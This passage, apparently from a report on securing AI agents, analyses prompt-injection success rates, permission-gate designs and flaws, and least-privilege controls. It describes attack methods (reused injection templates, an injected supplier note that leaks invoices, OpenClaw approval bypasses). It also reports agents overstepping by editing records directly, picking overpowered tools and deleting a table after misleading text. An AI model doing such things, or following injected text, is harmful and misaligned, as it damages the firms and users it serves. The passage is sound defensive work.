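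Another contest, described in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), tested ten models and five defences and offered a top prize of $8,000. Competitors knew the user's task and the task they had to make the agent perform. An attack counted only if the agent completed both, which is harder to achieve than diverting it. Dziemian and colleagues note that this kind of adaptive testing, in which attackers adjust their methods to a particular defence, easily bypassed published defences that had reported attack success rates of 0%.

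AI companies also publish results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results from two tests of indirect injection. On OpenAI's own test, the model resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23% before. On a set of attacks from Gray Swan's competitions, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

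Smaller models from the same family did less well. 鲍 reports in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks and GPT-6 Luna resisted 95.80%. If Astra was given the same test, Luna failed about 20 times as often. OpenAI gave Luna to ChatGPT's free users in October.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that summarised the card, reports that adaptive attacks in coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5, compared with 2.09% against the earlier Opus 4.8. Anthropic has since released newer versions, and OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November.

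Dziemian and colleagues retried successful attacks from the competition on more models. Of these attacks, 16% worked on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% on the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Test | Attempts | What the attacker had | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan competition, 13 models | About 272,000 in total | The conversation and the target action | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's own test | Averaged over queries to the model | An automated attacker of the kind OpenAI uses in training | 0.21% |
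| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan's attacks | Up to 15 per scenario | 1,810 selected attacks from earlier competitions | 8.5% chance of at least one success |
| Claude Fable 5, coding | 200 per scenario | The ability to adapt the attack | 0.41% |

### Why the figures can't be ranked

In the table, the 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro is the share of single attempts that worked, while the 8.5% for Astra is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would work. At Gemini's rate, the chance of at least one success in 15 independent attempts would be about 74%.

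The attacks also differed. Competitors could study a model's responses and try again, whereas the attacks on Astra predated its release. But Gray Swan had selected those attacks, so they were probably better than the average attempt in the competition. The first difference favours Astra and the second favours the models in the competition, and nobody can correct for them by adjusting the percentages.

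The meaning of Fable's 0.41% also depends on what it measures. If it is the share of single attempts that succeed, an attacker with 200 independent attempts would have a 56% chance of getting through. If it is the share of scenarios broken at least once in 200 attempts, an attacker who tried 200 times would still almost always fail.

The same model can get very different results on different tests. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate on Gray Swan's attacks was 27.0%, but it followed instructions planted on a simulated message board 52% of the time, while Astra never followed them. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the message board test to provoke failures.

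How often an injection works also depends on the kind of instruction it contains. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested injections in synthetic versions of the documents companies use to show they comply with technical rules. Three small open models followed the injected text more than 83% of the time on average, and Claude Sonnet 5 followed it 10.7% of the time. But Sonnet's rate was only 2% for instructions to leak data and 0% for attempts to override its instructions outright, so other kinds of attack must have worked much more often. The 10.7% average is therefore a poor guide to the risk of leaks.

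Comparisons between two models are more reliable when the same tester uses the same attacks and settings on both. By that standard, the fall from 27.0% to 8.5% between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra is good evidence of progress, but it can't show that Astra is safer than Fable 5.

### Two hundred attempts

A low success rate offers less protection when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

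1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Sending 200 emails costs an attacker almost nothing. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%. At 0.21%, the rate from OpenAI's own test of Astra, the chance would still be about 34%.

Real attempts aren't independent, however. In figures VentureBeat reports from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded when the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning but no additional safeguards. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would have passed 78% after eight tries and come very close to 100% long before the 200th. The actual figure after 200 attempts was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a constrained coding environment, none of the 200 attempts worked.

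One likely explanation is that the average combined easy and difficult cases. An attacker may succeed almost immediately in some situations and fail every time in others, so further attempts add little. Results were similarly split in the Gray Swan competition, where competitors made about 12,000 attempts in all and beat Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, but never in the other 24. The 63% calculation overstates the risk to an agent in one of those 24 scenarios and may understate it in one of the 13.

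Attackers can also reuse what works, so their attempts are not independent. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. Between 44% and 81% of the attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models, depending on the model. A single template, with small changes, succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Someone who copies a proven attack therefore has a far better than 0.5% chance of succeeding on the first try.

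David C advises companies to watch for failed tool calls, one of the more practical defences, because an attacker will probably need several tries to refine an attack. That works if the attacker practises on the company's own agent, but anyone can install OpenClaw, connect it to the same model and practise at home. The dental software firm might then receive only the final version, in one ordinary-looking email.

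### Whether training and filters will be enough

One view is that training and filters will eventually make prompt injection a tolerable risk. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that learns to attack other models through self-play, in which attacker and defender improve by training against each other. OpenAI uses the attacks to teach its models to resist malicious instructions while still completing the user's task. An automated attacker can improve along with the models it tests, whereas human testers can't produce enough new attacks to keep up.

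The results support this view. OpenAI's 99.79% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test used the same kind of attacker as the training. Astra's improvement on Gray Swan's attacks is more convincing, because those attacks came from a competition outside the company. Dziemian and colleagues also found that a model's resistance depended more on its developer's training methods than on its general ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, a Chinese model, scored similarly on a difficult science test, but their injection rates were 8.5% and 4.8%. If training makes that much difference, companies with weak results can probably improve them.

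A classifier may also catch an attack before the model reads it, and a company can update the classifier within hours of learning about a new method. Developers can mark outsiders' text so that the model recognises it more easily. Microsoft found that this makes injection harder, according to David C. An attacker would then have to defeat the classifier, the marking and the model's training with one piece of text.

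The opposing view is that no filter can stop every injected instruction, because there are endless ways to phrase one. An attacker can keep rewording a blocked instruction until a version gets through. For example, after Google blocked the calendar attacks on Gemini, SafeBreach found another way in, and Google improved its classifier. SafeBreach concluded that such fixes will not be enough as long as one model receives both trusted instructions and outsiders' text.

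A support mailbox is especially hard to filter because most legitimate emails also contain instructions. Customers ask the firm to correct an invoice, resend a password link or change an address. Removing every request would make the assistant useless, so the filter would have to judge which ones the firm wanted carried out. That depends on who the customer is and what the firm has agreed with them, and the email alone may not include that information.

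David C accepts that training and marking reduce the risk, and OpenAI's own figures put the attack success rate above zero. The two sides disagree about how much should depend on further progress. If the risk will soon be tolerable, a company can reasonably give its agents more access as success rates fall. If some injections will always get through, the company has to assume that an attacker can sometimes direct every tool the agent can use, and decide whether it could accept the consequences. David C recommends the second approach, and advises against using a language model at all where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

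The second approach is safer as long as attackers can reuse what works and practise in private, because an average success rate doesn't show whether somebody already has an attack that works on a particular system. The dental software firm could still keep its assistant under this approach. The firm could tolerate a malicious email spoiling a summary and wasting a developer's morning, but not the same email changing the product its customers have installed, even once in several hundred attempts.

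## Permission gating: asking before the agent acts

The dental software firm can't count on its assistant to ignore every malicious email, so it can add a permission gate, which is a check by a person or a program that an action must pass before it runs. The check applies to the action itself, whatever text led the model to request it, so it can stop a harmful change to the product even if no one has noticed the malicious email.

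### Who or what approves

A permission gate can let a person, a fixed rule or a second model decide whether the agent may act. People can draw on knowledge that nobody wrote down, but they are slow and get tired. A fixed rule, such as an allowlist of commands, is consistent but covers only the cases that somebody foresaw. A second model can judge unforeseen cases quickly, but it will get some wrong.

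Most products combine these. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes settings that make the program ask about every command, only about commands missing from the allowlist, or about none. If the program needs an answer and can't reach anyone, it blocks the command by default. OpenAI's Codex lets most actions run inside a sandbox and requires approval only for actions outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a snapshot of OpenAI's own use in which 720 of 10,000 actions needed approval. A second model reviewed those 720 and refused seven.

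### Claude Code's permission flow

Suppose a developer at the firm uses Claude Code in manual mode, and the model requests the command that runs the project's tests. According to Anthropic's documentation, the program handles the request as follows.

1. It compares the command with the developer's rules, first those that deny, then those that require a prompt, then those that allow. The first match decides, so a narrow permission can't override a broad ban.
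2. If no rule matches, it checks whether the command only reads information. Most such commands run without a prompt.
3. Otherwise, it shows the developer the command. She can approve it once, approve it and tell the program not to ask again, or refuse. Some prompts also let her switch to automatic approval.
4. If she refuses and gives a reason, the model receives the reason and continues. If she gives none, the program normally stops and waits for her.

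Choosing "Don't ask again" saves an allow rule in the project's settings file, which is how passwords ended up there. The rule applies to every later session anywhere in that repository. In Anthropic's example, the rule ends with a wildcard, so it covers the test command with any options. Permission to edit files, by contrast, lasts only until the session ends.

The prompt shows the developer exactly which commands the rule will cover. But the rule matches the text of a command, and the test command runs whatever tests the project contains at the time. If the agent later rewrites the tests, the earlier approval will still let it run them.

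Rules that people write themselves are often much broader. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Many of these rules let any Python or JavaScript program run, which in practice permits almost anything. Rules that forbid a command can be bypassed, because they match its usual form but not every other way to start the same program. Anthropic recommends a sandbox for limits that must be enforced reliably.

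New Claude Code sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans have started in auto mode since August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the original design, in which the agent could read files and edit those inside the project without review. A second model, used as a classifier, reviewed all other actions in two stages. A quick first stage leaned towards blocking, and a slower second stage reconsidered whatever the first had flagged. The classifier read the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might have biased it towards approval, or tool results, which might have contained injected text.

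When the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to decide. This works less well when nobody is watching. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) notes that scheduled runs normally start in auto mode, and that a run that needs a person's answer waits until somebody opens the session.

### Four conditions for a working gate

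Under European payment rules, the code that confirms an online payment is valid for one amount and one payee, and changing either invalidates the code. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) applies the same idea to agents. It argues that an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent can't produce the approval itself and the approval is tied to the exact action that runs.

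A permission gate has to cover every route to the action, show the approver what will happen, tie the approval to that exact action, and cancel the approval if the action changes. Published flaws show what happens when each condition fails.

Claude Code's auto mode did not check every action. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) tested it on 128 deliberately vague tasks. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 36.8% never reached the classifier because they were edits to files inside the project. When an agent lacked the usual command for cleaning up old files, it often edited the underlying records directly, with much the same effect. Anthropic had exempted these edits because developers can review and reverse them through version control. That is reasonable for source code, but not for a file that controls a running system. CertiK found a similar gap in OpenClaw, whose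 sandbox restrictions didn't always apply to sessions started by other sessions.

OpenClaw also had a flaw that could lead the owner to approve one program while OpenClaw started another. According to GitLab Advisory Database's *GHSA-hwpq-rrpf-pgcq* (2026), the approval prompt displayed the command with some spaces removed, but the software ran the original. Displaying and running the same stored copy of the command prevents this.

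Even an accurate permission prompt may reveal little about an action's effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of them. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but the prompt doesn't show what the script contains.

In another OpenClaw flaw, a permanent approval covered more than the owner had agreed to. If an owner chose "allow always" for a command that used one program to start another, OpenClaw could save the approval for the starter program. Later commands could use that program to run something else without a prompt. OSV's *GHSA-6j27-pc5c-m8w8* (2026) rates the flaw as medium severity. Claude Code avoids the problem for some such programs by ignoring general rules for them, so the user has to approve a complete command.

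GitLab Advisory Database's *GHSA-8g75-q649-6pv6* (2026) explains that when an OpenClaw owner approved running a script, the approval also stayed valid if someone changed the script before it ran, so the same command could do something the owner hadn't approved. The developers began checking that the file hadn't changed, but only for a fixed list of programs that run scripts. OSV's *GHSA-qc36-x95h-7j53* records that scripts run by other programs went unchecked until version 2026.3.11, which refuses to run a script when it can't tell which file to check. The Docker Sandboxes flaw and the MCP tools whose descriptions changed after approval broke the same condition.

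### How well people approve

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts in Anthropic's March 2026 figures and 97% in its August figures. These rates don't prove that users were careless, because someone who judged every request correctly would also accept almost all of them if almost all were harmless.

In an Anthropic experiment, 1,053 paid testers knew they were under evaluation but not what the study was measuring. Partway through, the company running the experiment replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

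The testers had nothing of their own at risk, so a developer protecting her own company's database would probably do better. Anthropic also used the results to justify a change to its product. The decline during a session is harder to dismiss, although testers who clicked quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts.

Better permission prompts seem to help. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each saw one of four kinds of prompt. Between them they made 960 decisions about an agent's requests, half of which were harmful.

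| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original restrictions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated in a sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

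The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, but the overall fall is large. Answering 100 prompts a day would take about 55 minutes with the most informative kind, compared with 27 with the least. The volunteers also had unusual reason to be alert, because every second request was harmful.

People may also approve actions that a model has correctly referred to them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. In one group, a model reviewed each action first and passed all seven to the person, who approved them 46% of the time. Some of these approvals were sensible, since one action was only a call to the airport to confirm a flight. But 39% of the group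 approved buying a $25 lounge pass that nobody had requested.

Another group in Yan's study wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed those decisions until the agent tried to act. The rules reduced prompts from 18 to about 11, but the group blocked only 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for people who reviewed each action individually. Yan had recruited some of this group later than the others, so the comparison isn't fully randomised.

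Prompts can also lead people to turn off permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* links 80 of its 290 damage reports to automatic approval, which some users had turned on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed, according to Anthropic's August figures. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or deadlines more than trust. A program that stops asking after repeated approvals could therefore be relying on approvals its user gave out of fatigue.

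### How well models approve

Published error rates for automatic approvers vary widely. Anthropic and OpenAI report that their approvers miss about 1% to 17% of harmful actions, depending on the test. But *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that three products approved most of the actions that exceeded the user's authority.

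| Test | Harmful or unauthorised actions | Missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, real cases of doing too much (Anthropic) | 52 | 17% | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Claude Code, synthetic data leaks (Anthropic) | 1,000 | 5.7% | Not tested |
| Claude Code, tester study (Anthropic) | 1,053 | 11% | Not tested |
| Codex, synthetic cases of doing too much (Trębacz and colleagues) | Number not stated | 9.7% | 0.9% of requests that users had approved |
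| Claude Code, vague tasks (Ji and colleagues) | Part of 253 actions | 81% | 31.9% of those reviewed |
| Claude Code, vague tasks (Yang and colleagues) | 24 | 54% | 37% of 52 |
| Codex, vague tasks (Yang and colleagues) | 84 | 93% | 10% of 116 |
| Qwen Code, vague tasks (Yang and colleagues) | 35 | 80% | 31% of 49 |

Some samples are small. With 52 cases, a measured rate of 17% is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 30%. The last three rows also can't be used to rank the products, because each approver judged its own agent's actions.

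The companies' figures differ so much from the others mostly because the tasks were different. An approver can tell from a command's text that it will wipe a database. But in one of the vague tasks, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files, and under the correct answer it could delete only that user's own files, a restriction the request didn't mention. Of the 143 unauthorised actions that Yang and colleagues recorded, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, so someone new to the team would have made many of the same mistakes.

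When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating what the agent could change, the approvers' miss rates on the same actions fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and they also blocked fewer harmless actions. When the agents repeated the tasks with the added sentence, they requested no unauthorised actions in 384 runs. Using a stronger model as the approver did not reliably help. However, the added sentences came from the benchmark's answers, and a real user might forget a rule or state it wrongly.

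Approvers sometimes detect a problem and approve the action anyway. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. Even with the rules stated, Codex's approver allowed 16 of 30 actions that it had rated as poorly authorised and medium-risk, usually because the damage seemed limited or reversible.

Trajectory Labs, a testing company hired by Anthropic, made 720 prompt injection attempts against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models with no gate, so the models' own resistance explains almost all of this result. The effect of gating is easier to see with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Codex's automatic review, so the gate and the sandbox it guards stopped about two-thirds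 of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

### An invented example: one team's year

Suppose each member of a team of 20 gets 100 permission requests a day, 250 days a year, and one request in 5,000 is harmful. The team will get 500,000 requests a year, 100 of them harmful. A gate that detects 90% of the harmful requests will let 10 through, and one that detects 50% will let 50 through. At the 13.6% detection rate of Anthropic's testers, 86 would get through.

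Each person would see a harmful request about once every ten weeks, after approving thousands of harmless ones. People would be unlikely to stay alert under those conditions.

An automatic approver that blocked 0.4% of harmless requests would also raise about 2,000 false alarms a year, or more than 20 for every harmful request it caught at a 90% detection rate. If it passed every blocked request to a person, though, each member of the team would get only about two a week.

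These totals are calculated as if harmful requests were accidents, but an attacker can vary a request and try again. If a gate detects 90% of harmful requests, an attacker who makes three independent attempts has a 27% chance of getting at least one through. This is a good reason for Claude Code's rule that a person must step in after three blocks in a row.

### What gating does for keys, authority and injection

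Gating does little to protect a key that has already leaked. If the dental software firm's API key is in a provider's log, a thief can use it without going through the firm's gate. A gate can stop the agent from posting a file of passwords in a public repository. But many gates let the agent read files without asking, so a password can reach the model provider before any permission prompt appears.

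Whether a permission prompt stops privilege escalation depends on who answers it. If the bookkeeper asks the assistant to change the product's code and the prompt appears in her own Slack conversation, she can approve her own request. Kodathala and colleagues point to a case from *Agents of Chaos* in which an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset, and the non-owner who had requested the reset confirmed it both times. The firm's prompt should go to a developer through a channel where neither the bookkeeper nor the assistant can answer it. Even then, a gate can't stop an attacker who uses a software flaw to change the gate's rules.

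Gating is most useful against a prompt injection that leads to a visibly harmful action. If a customer's email persuades the assistant to delete the repository, anyone who reads the permission request will probably refuse. An attacker would do better to make the harmful step look routine. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Injected text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a report, and the agent then asks to send that report to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, so the approver can spot the problem only if they know what went into the file several steps earlier.

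Hossain and colleagues designed their most informative prompt for requests that depend on earlier steps. It helped, but volunteers still approved 22 of 80 harmful requests of this kind. When the problem ran through several intermediate files, the prompt did no better than a plain log.

### Fewer prompts, and who should answer them

Anthropic's users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Some of them must reject a plan because they prefer a different design, but people evidently do read plans, and one decision on a plan can replace dozens of prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products and research designs that already use plan approval, including the coding agent Devin, which asks for approval of the plan and again before its changes are merged into the main code.

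The agent may read a malicious email after the user approves its plan, so the gate also has to stop any later action that departs from the plan. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show whether the user can undo an action. That would also help designers decide which prompts to remove. A mistaken edit to a draft takes a few minutes to fix, but an email can't be recalled once a customer has read it.

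When an agent asks for permission less often, a second model usually decides the remaining cases. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that this is safer than asking people constantly, but notes that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on prompt injection. He also doubts that any approver could detect a malicious software package if its instructions made running it look like an ordinary part of testing. OpenAI's testers misled Codex's approver into allowing commands, and Trębacz and colleagues don't expect such systems to provide firm guarantees. Anthropic describes auto mode as "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

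Anthropic kept tool results from its classifier because they may contain injected text, but Yang and colleagues found that models approving actions needed those results to judge some of them. When an agent asked to cancel a job by its number, for example, only an earlier tool result showed whose job it was. Given clear rules, models missed 60% of unauthorised cancellations without the tool results and 4% with them. To avoid passing on the full tool result, ordinary software could look up the job's owner and give the approving model only that fact.

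The evidence favours a model over a tired person for the hundreds of small decisions in a working day, but none of these studies tested a rested person making one important decision with the relevant facts in view. The dental software firm could let fixed rules and a second model handle routine requests, and have a developer read every change to the product before customers receive it. She might do this a few times a week. She could still overlook a harmful line in a long change, so Willison prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do serious harm.

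## Least privilege: giving the agent only what the task needs

Least privilege is the rule that each part of a system gets only the access its task needs. If an agent can't reach a tool or a piece of data, nobody has to judge its requests to use it. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave the rule its standard form in a 1975 paper on protecting information in computers. They wrote that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly because this limits the damage from an accident or a mistake. It also leaves fewer programs to examine when somebody misuses a privilege.

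Least privilege is easiest to apply when the job is known in advance. An administrator can list the files that an invoice-printing program needs because it does the same thing every day. An agent's job depends on the next message. A developer at the dental software firm may ask the assistant to summarise bug reports in the morning and repair the invoice page in the afternoon. If the firm grants access only once, that access has to cover both jobs, so the assistant can change the product even while it is summarising.

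*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives a real example. If a user connects an agent to GitHub with an older type of token, the agent can use roughly 40 tools on all the user's repositories, and 16 of them can make changes. Summarising the open issues in one repository takes two read-only tools. A token limited to those two would be safer, but it would fail as soon as the user asked for a code change.

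Even for a known task, there may be no single smallest permission. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that two permissions can each be enough for a task without either containing the other. For example, an agent might be able to count unread support emails with access to either the headers of every message or the full text of one folder, and somebody has to decide which is less dangerous.

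### What a smaller token changes

Suppose the dental software firm has 40 repositories, and the assistant's token allows five actions in each: reading code, changing code, answering bug reports, changing settings and deleting the repository. The token then allows 40 × 5 = 200 combinations of repository and action. To correct the dates on a customer's invoices, the assistant only has to read and change code in one repository, so a token for that task would allow 2 combinations.

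| | What shrinks | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked token | What a thief can do with it, from 200 combinations to 2 | The chance that it leaks |
| Privilege escalation | What people can get the assistant to do beyond their own rights | The bookkeeper can still have the product's code changed |
| Prompt injection | What injected text can make the assistant do in the repositories | The chance that the model follows the text |

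The reduction in combinations overstates the benefit, because the two that remain include the one the firm fears most, a harmful change to the product. Deleting an abandoned test project counts equally but matters far less. The smaller token helps most when the attacker wants something unrelated to the task.

### Fixed, inherited and per-task limits

An administrator can set fixed limits once for everything the agent does. Microsoft (2026) recommends giving each agent its own identity, a named owner and roles that match small units of work, such as drafting a support ticket. Ordinary software can enforce these limits whatever the model has read. But the limits tend to loosen over time. In Microsoft's example, a team gives an agent read-only access, later wants it to fix the problems it finds, and grants more access than the new job needs. Permissions also add up across tools, so an attacker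 who manipulates an agent gets the combined powers of all its tools, according to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems.

Under an inherited limit, the agent has the rights of the person asking, as in Hardy's scheme. According to Compass Security, Microsoft's identity system lets an agent either use its own permissions or act on behalf of a user. An inherited limit would stop the bookkeeper from changing the code, but it does much less when a developer is asking. If she can use all 40 repositories, so can the assistant, even if she only wants a summary of one bug report.

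A per-task limit removes access that the current request doesn't need. Microsoft suggests a small permanent role, plus extra access that ends when the work is done. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents (2026)* lists places to apply such a limit: which tools the model can see, whether the current step needs a tool, which recipient or file the tool may use, how much data comes back, and what the agent may pass to another agent.

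A firm can require an action to satisfy all three limits. The dental software firm might permanently bar the assistant from changing settings and deleting repositories, which would leave 120 of the 200 combinations. If the developer works on ten repositories, limiting the assistant to her rights would leave 30. Limiting it further to what the invoice task needs would leave 2. For the bookkeeper, none would be left.

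### Sandboxes

A sandbox applies least privilege to running code. Normally, a program that the assistant starts can read every file that the assistant's account can read. The firm could instead run the product's tests in a sandbox that contains a copy of the project and has no network connection. A malicious package in the project then couldn't read the mailbox password stored elsewhere on the server or send anything out.

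But a sandbox limits what code can reach on the computer, not what a credential can be used for elsewhere. If the sandbox contains the repository token and allows connections to the repository service, code inside it can use all 200 combinations. The firm needs both a closed sandbox and a narrow token, preferably a short-lived one held by a credential broker.

Sandboxes can also have flaws that let code escape. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) cites a test of 47 attack scenarios in which OpenClaw's default protections succeeded 17% of the time on average. Sandbox escapes and indirect prompt injection were the hardest attacks to stop. The test dates from March, so current versions may do better or worse.

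### How much unused access agents hold

Agents can connect to SQL databases through MCP servers, which are programs that offer them tools. *MAP* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared the access called for in the set-up instructions of 254 such public servers with the operations in their code. For 207 servers (81.5%), the instructions called for a more powerful class of access than the code appeared to use. The instructions for 47 servers explicitly called for full administrative rights, although 31 of those servers contained only operations that read or add records. One server's instructions recommended the highest level of access, although its code only read three tables describing the database.

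These figures describe instructions, which a careful owner may have ignored. The comparison also leaves out queries defined only at runtime, so some servers may need more access than their code suggests. Still, many owners probably copy the instructions as written, and it is hard to justify requesting administrative rights for a server that only reads three tables.

Ma and colleagues also tested what can happen when an agent has excess permissions. They gave an administrator login to a reporting tool that was meant only to read data. Misleading text in the agent's context led the agent to delete a table of users' names and email addresses. The database accepted the command because the login was valid.

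MAP sets a fixed limit on what each server can do, and the operating system enforces it from outside the server. An administrator marks each server as allowed to read, write or administer. MAP then inspects every outgoing database command and blocks any that exceeds the server's class. In tests on 123 working servers, it preserved normal behaviour and added an average of 28 microseconds to each query, though the number of queries a database could handle fell by 13.6%. MAP can stop a reporting tool from deleting a table, but it can't stop the tool from reading a table it shouldn't.

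Less is known about other kinds of MCP servers. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* that 1,438 of 2,562 servers used network functions and 1,237 used system functions. These counts show how much access the servers have, but not how much of it they need.

Excess access was common before agents. Parkinson and colleagues cite an analysis in which accounts on several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions. Agents add a new problem because they choose which of their tools to use, and they often choose a more powerful one than the task needs. In 544 test scenarios from *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), six of 11 agents did so more than 30% of the time. The paper's remedies include telling the model to prefer weaker tools and training it to use stronger ones only as a last resort. If the owner knows that the task doesn't need a tool,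 removing that tool is more reliable.

### What OpenClaw's users report

*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) examines what OpenClaw's users and developers complain about and recommend. The researchers, at York University in Toronto, published the study in October 2026. They started with more than 25,000 Reddit posts from January to July and 358 GitHub issues tagged as security problems. Two language models narrowed the posts to 1,218 candidates. People then checked these posts and the GitHub issues, keeping 162 posts and 180 issues.

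Two people independently labelled each report using the standard catalogue of software weaknesses, and a third settled disagreements. A report could get several labels, and there were 521 labels in total.

| Category | Labels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Access: missing logins, broad permissions | 184 | 35.3% |
| Exposure: private data reaching the wrong place | 96 | 18.4% |
| Injection: outsiders' input treated as instructions or code | 87 | 16.7% |
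| Execution: unsafe skills, plugins and other code | 61 | 11.7% |
| Secrets: poorly protected credentials | 35 | 6.7% |
| Network: services open to outsiders | 22 | 4.2% |
| Resources: runaway use of computing or paid services | 18 | 3.5% |
| Monitoring: missing logs and alerts | 18 | 3.5% |

The labels record unconfirmed reports, as Akhond and colleagues did not check whether an attacker could exploit each reported flaw. Reddit posts have about two labels each, compared with about one for GitHub issues, so they count for more. The 6.7% for secrets understates how often keys leak, since some reports under "exposure" also involve keys. "Injection" includes ordinary failures to check input as well as prompt injection.

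The study probably missed some relevant posts too. The researchers read 200 posts that both models had rejected and found none that belonged, but a sample of that size can't rule out an error rate of 1.5%. Across so many rejected posts, that rate could mean more missed reports than the 162 they found.

Akhond and colleagues also extracted 543 suggested remedies from the Reddit comments. Access control and least privilege were the most common at 27%, followed by isolation, such as containers and virtual machines, at 17%. Monitoring accounted for 14% and checking skills and plugins for 12%, while managing credentials, human approval and restricting network access accounted for 10% each. One commenter advised giving an agent a GitHub token that could only propose changes, so that a person would have to accept them. Another insisted on a container with read-only permissions.

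These shares measure how often people recommend something, not how well it works. A Reddit user can narrow a token's permissions in a few minutes but can't retrain a model, which may explain part of the ranking. The comments show that many owners had to add protections that OpenClaw could have included by default.

### Progent: a policy for each task

Few people want to write new permissions before every request, so some systems have a model write them. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the best-known. Its policies are lists of rules about tools and their arguments, the details of a request such as a message's recipient. A rule might allow the assistant to send Slack messages only to the developer who is asking.

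Suppose she asks the assistant to find a customer's email about wrong invoice dates and fix the problem. Before the assistant reads any outsider's text, a model writes a first policy from her request alone, perhaps allowing only a search of the support mailbox. Ordinary software checks every tool call against the policy and blocks any call that no rule allows. Once the assistant has the email, the model may propose adding permission to edit the file that prints invoices.

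That is the dangerous moment, because the email could also contain injected text. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI (2026)* criticised an earlier version of Progent because malicious text in a tool's result might lead the model to relax the policy. The current version, from May 2026, therefore has a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compare the old policy with the new one. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, the new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

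A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

An update needs approval from a person or a predefined rule if the new policy would allow any call that the old one blocked. In tests on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, only 6% of updates needed approval.

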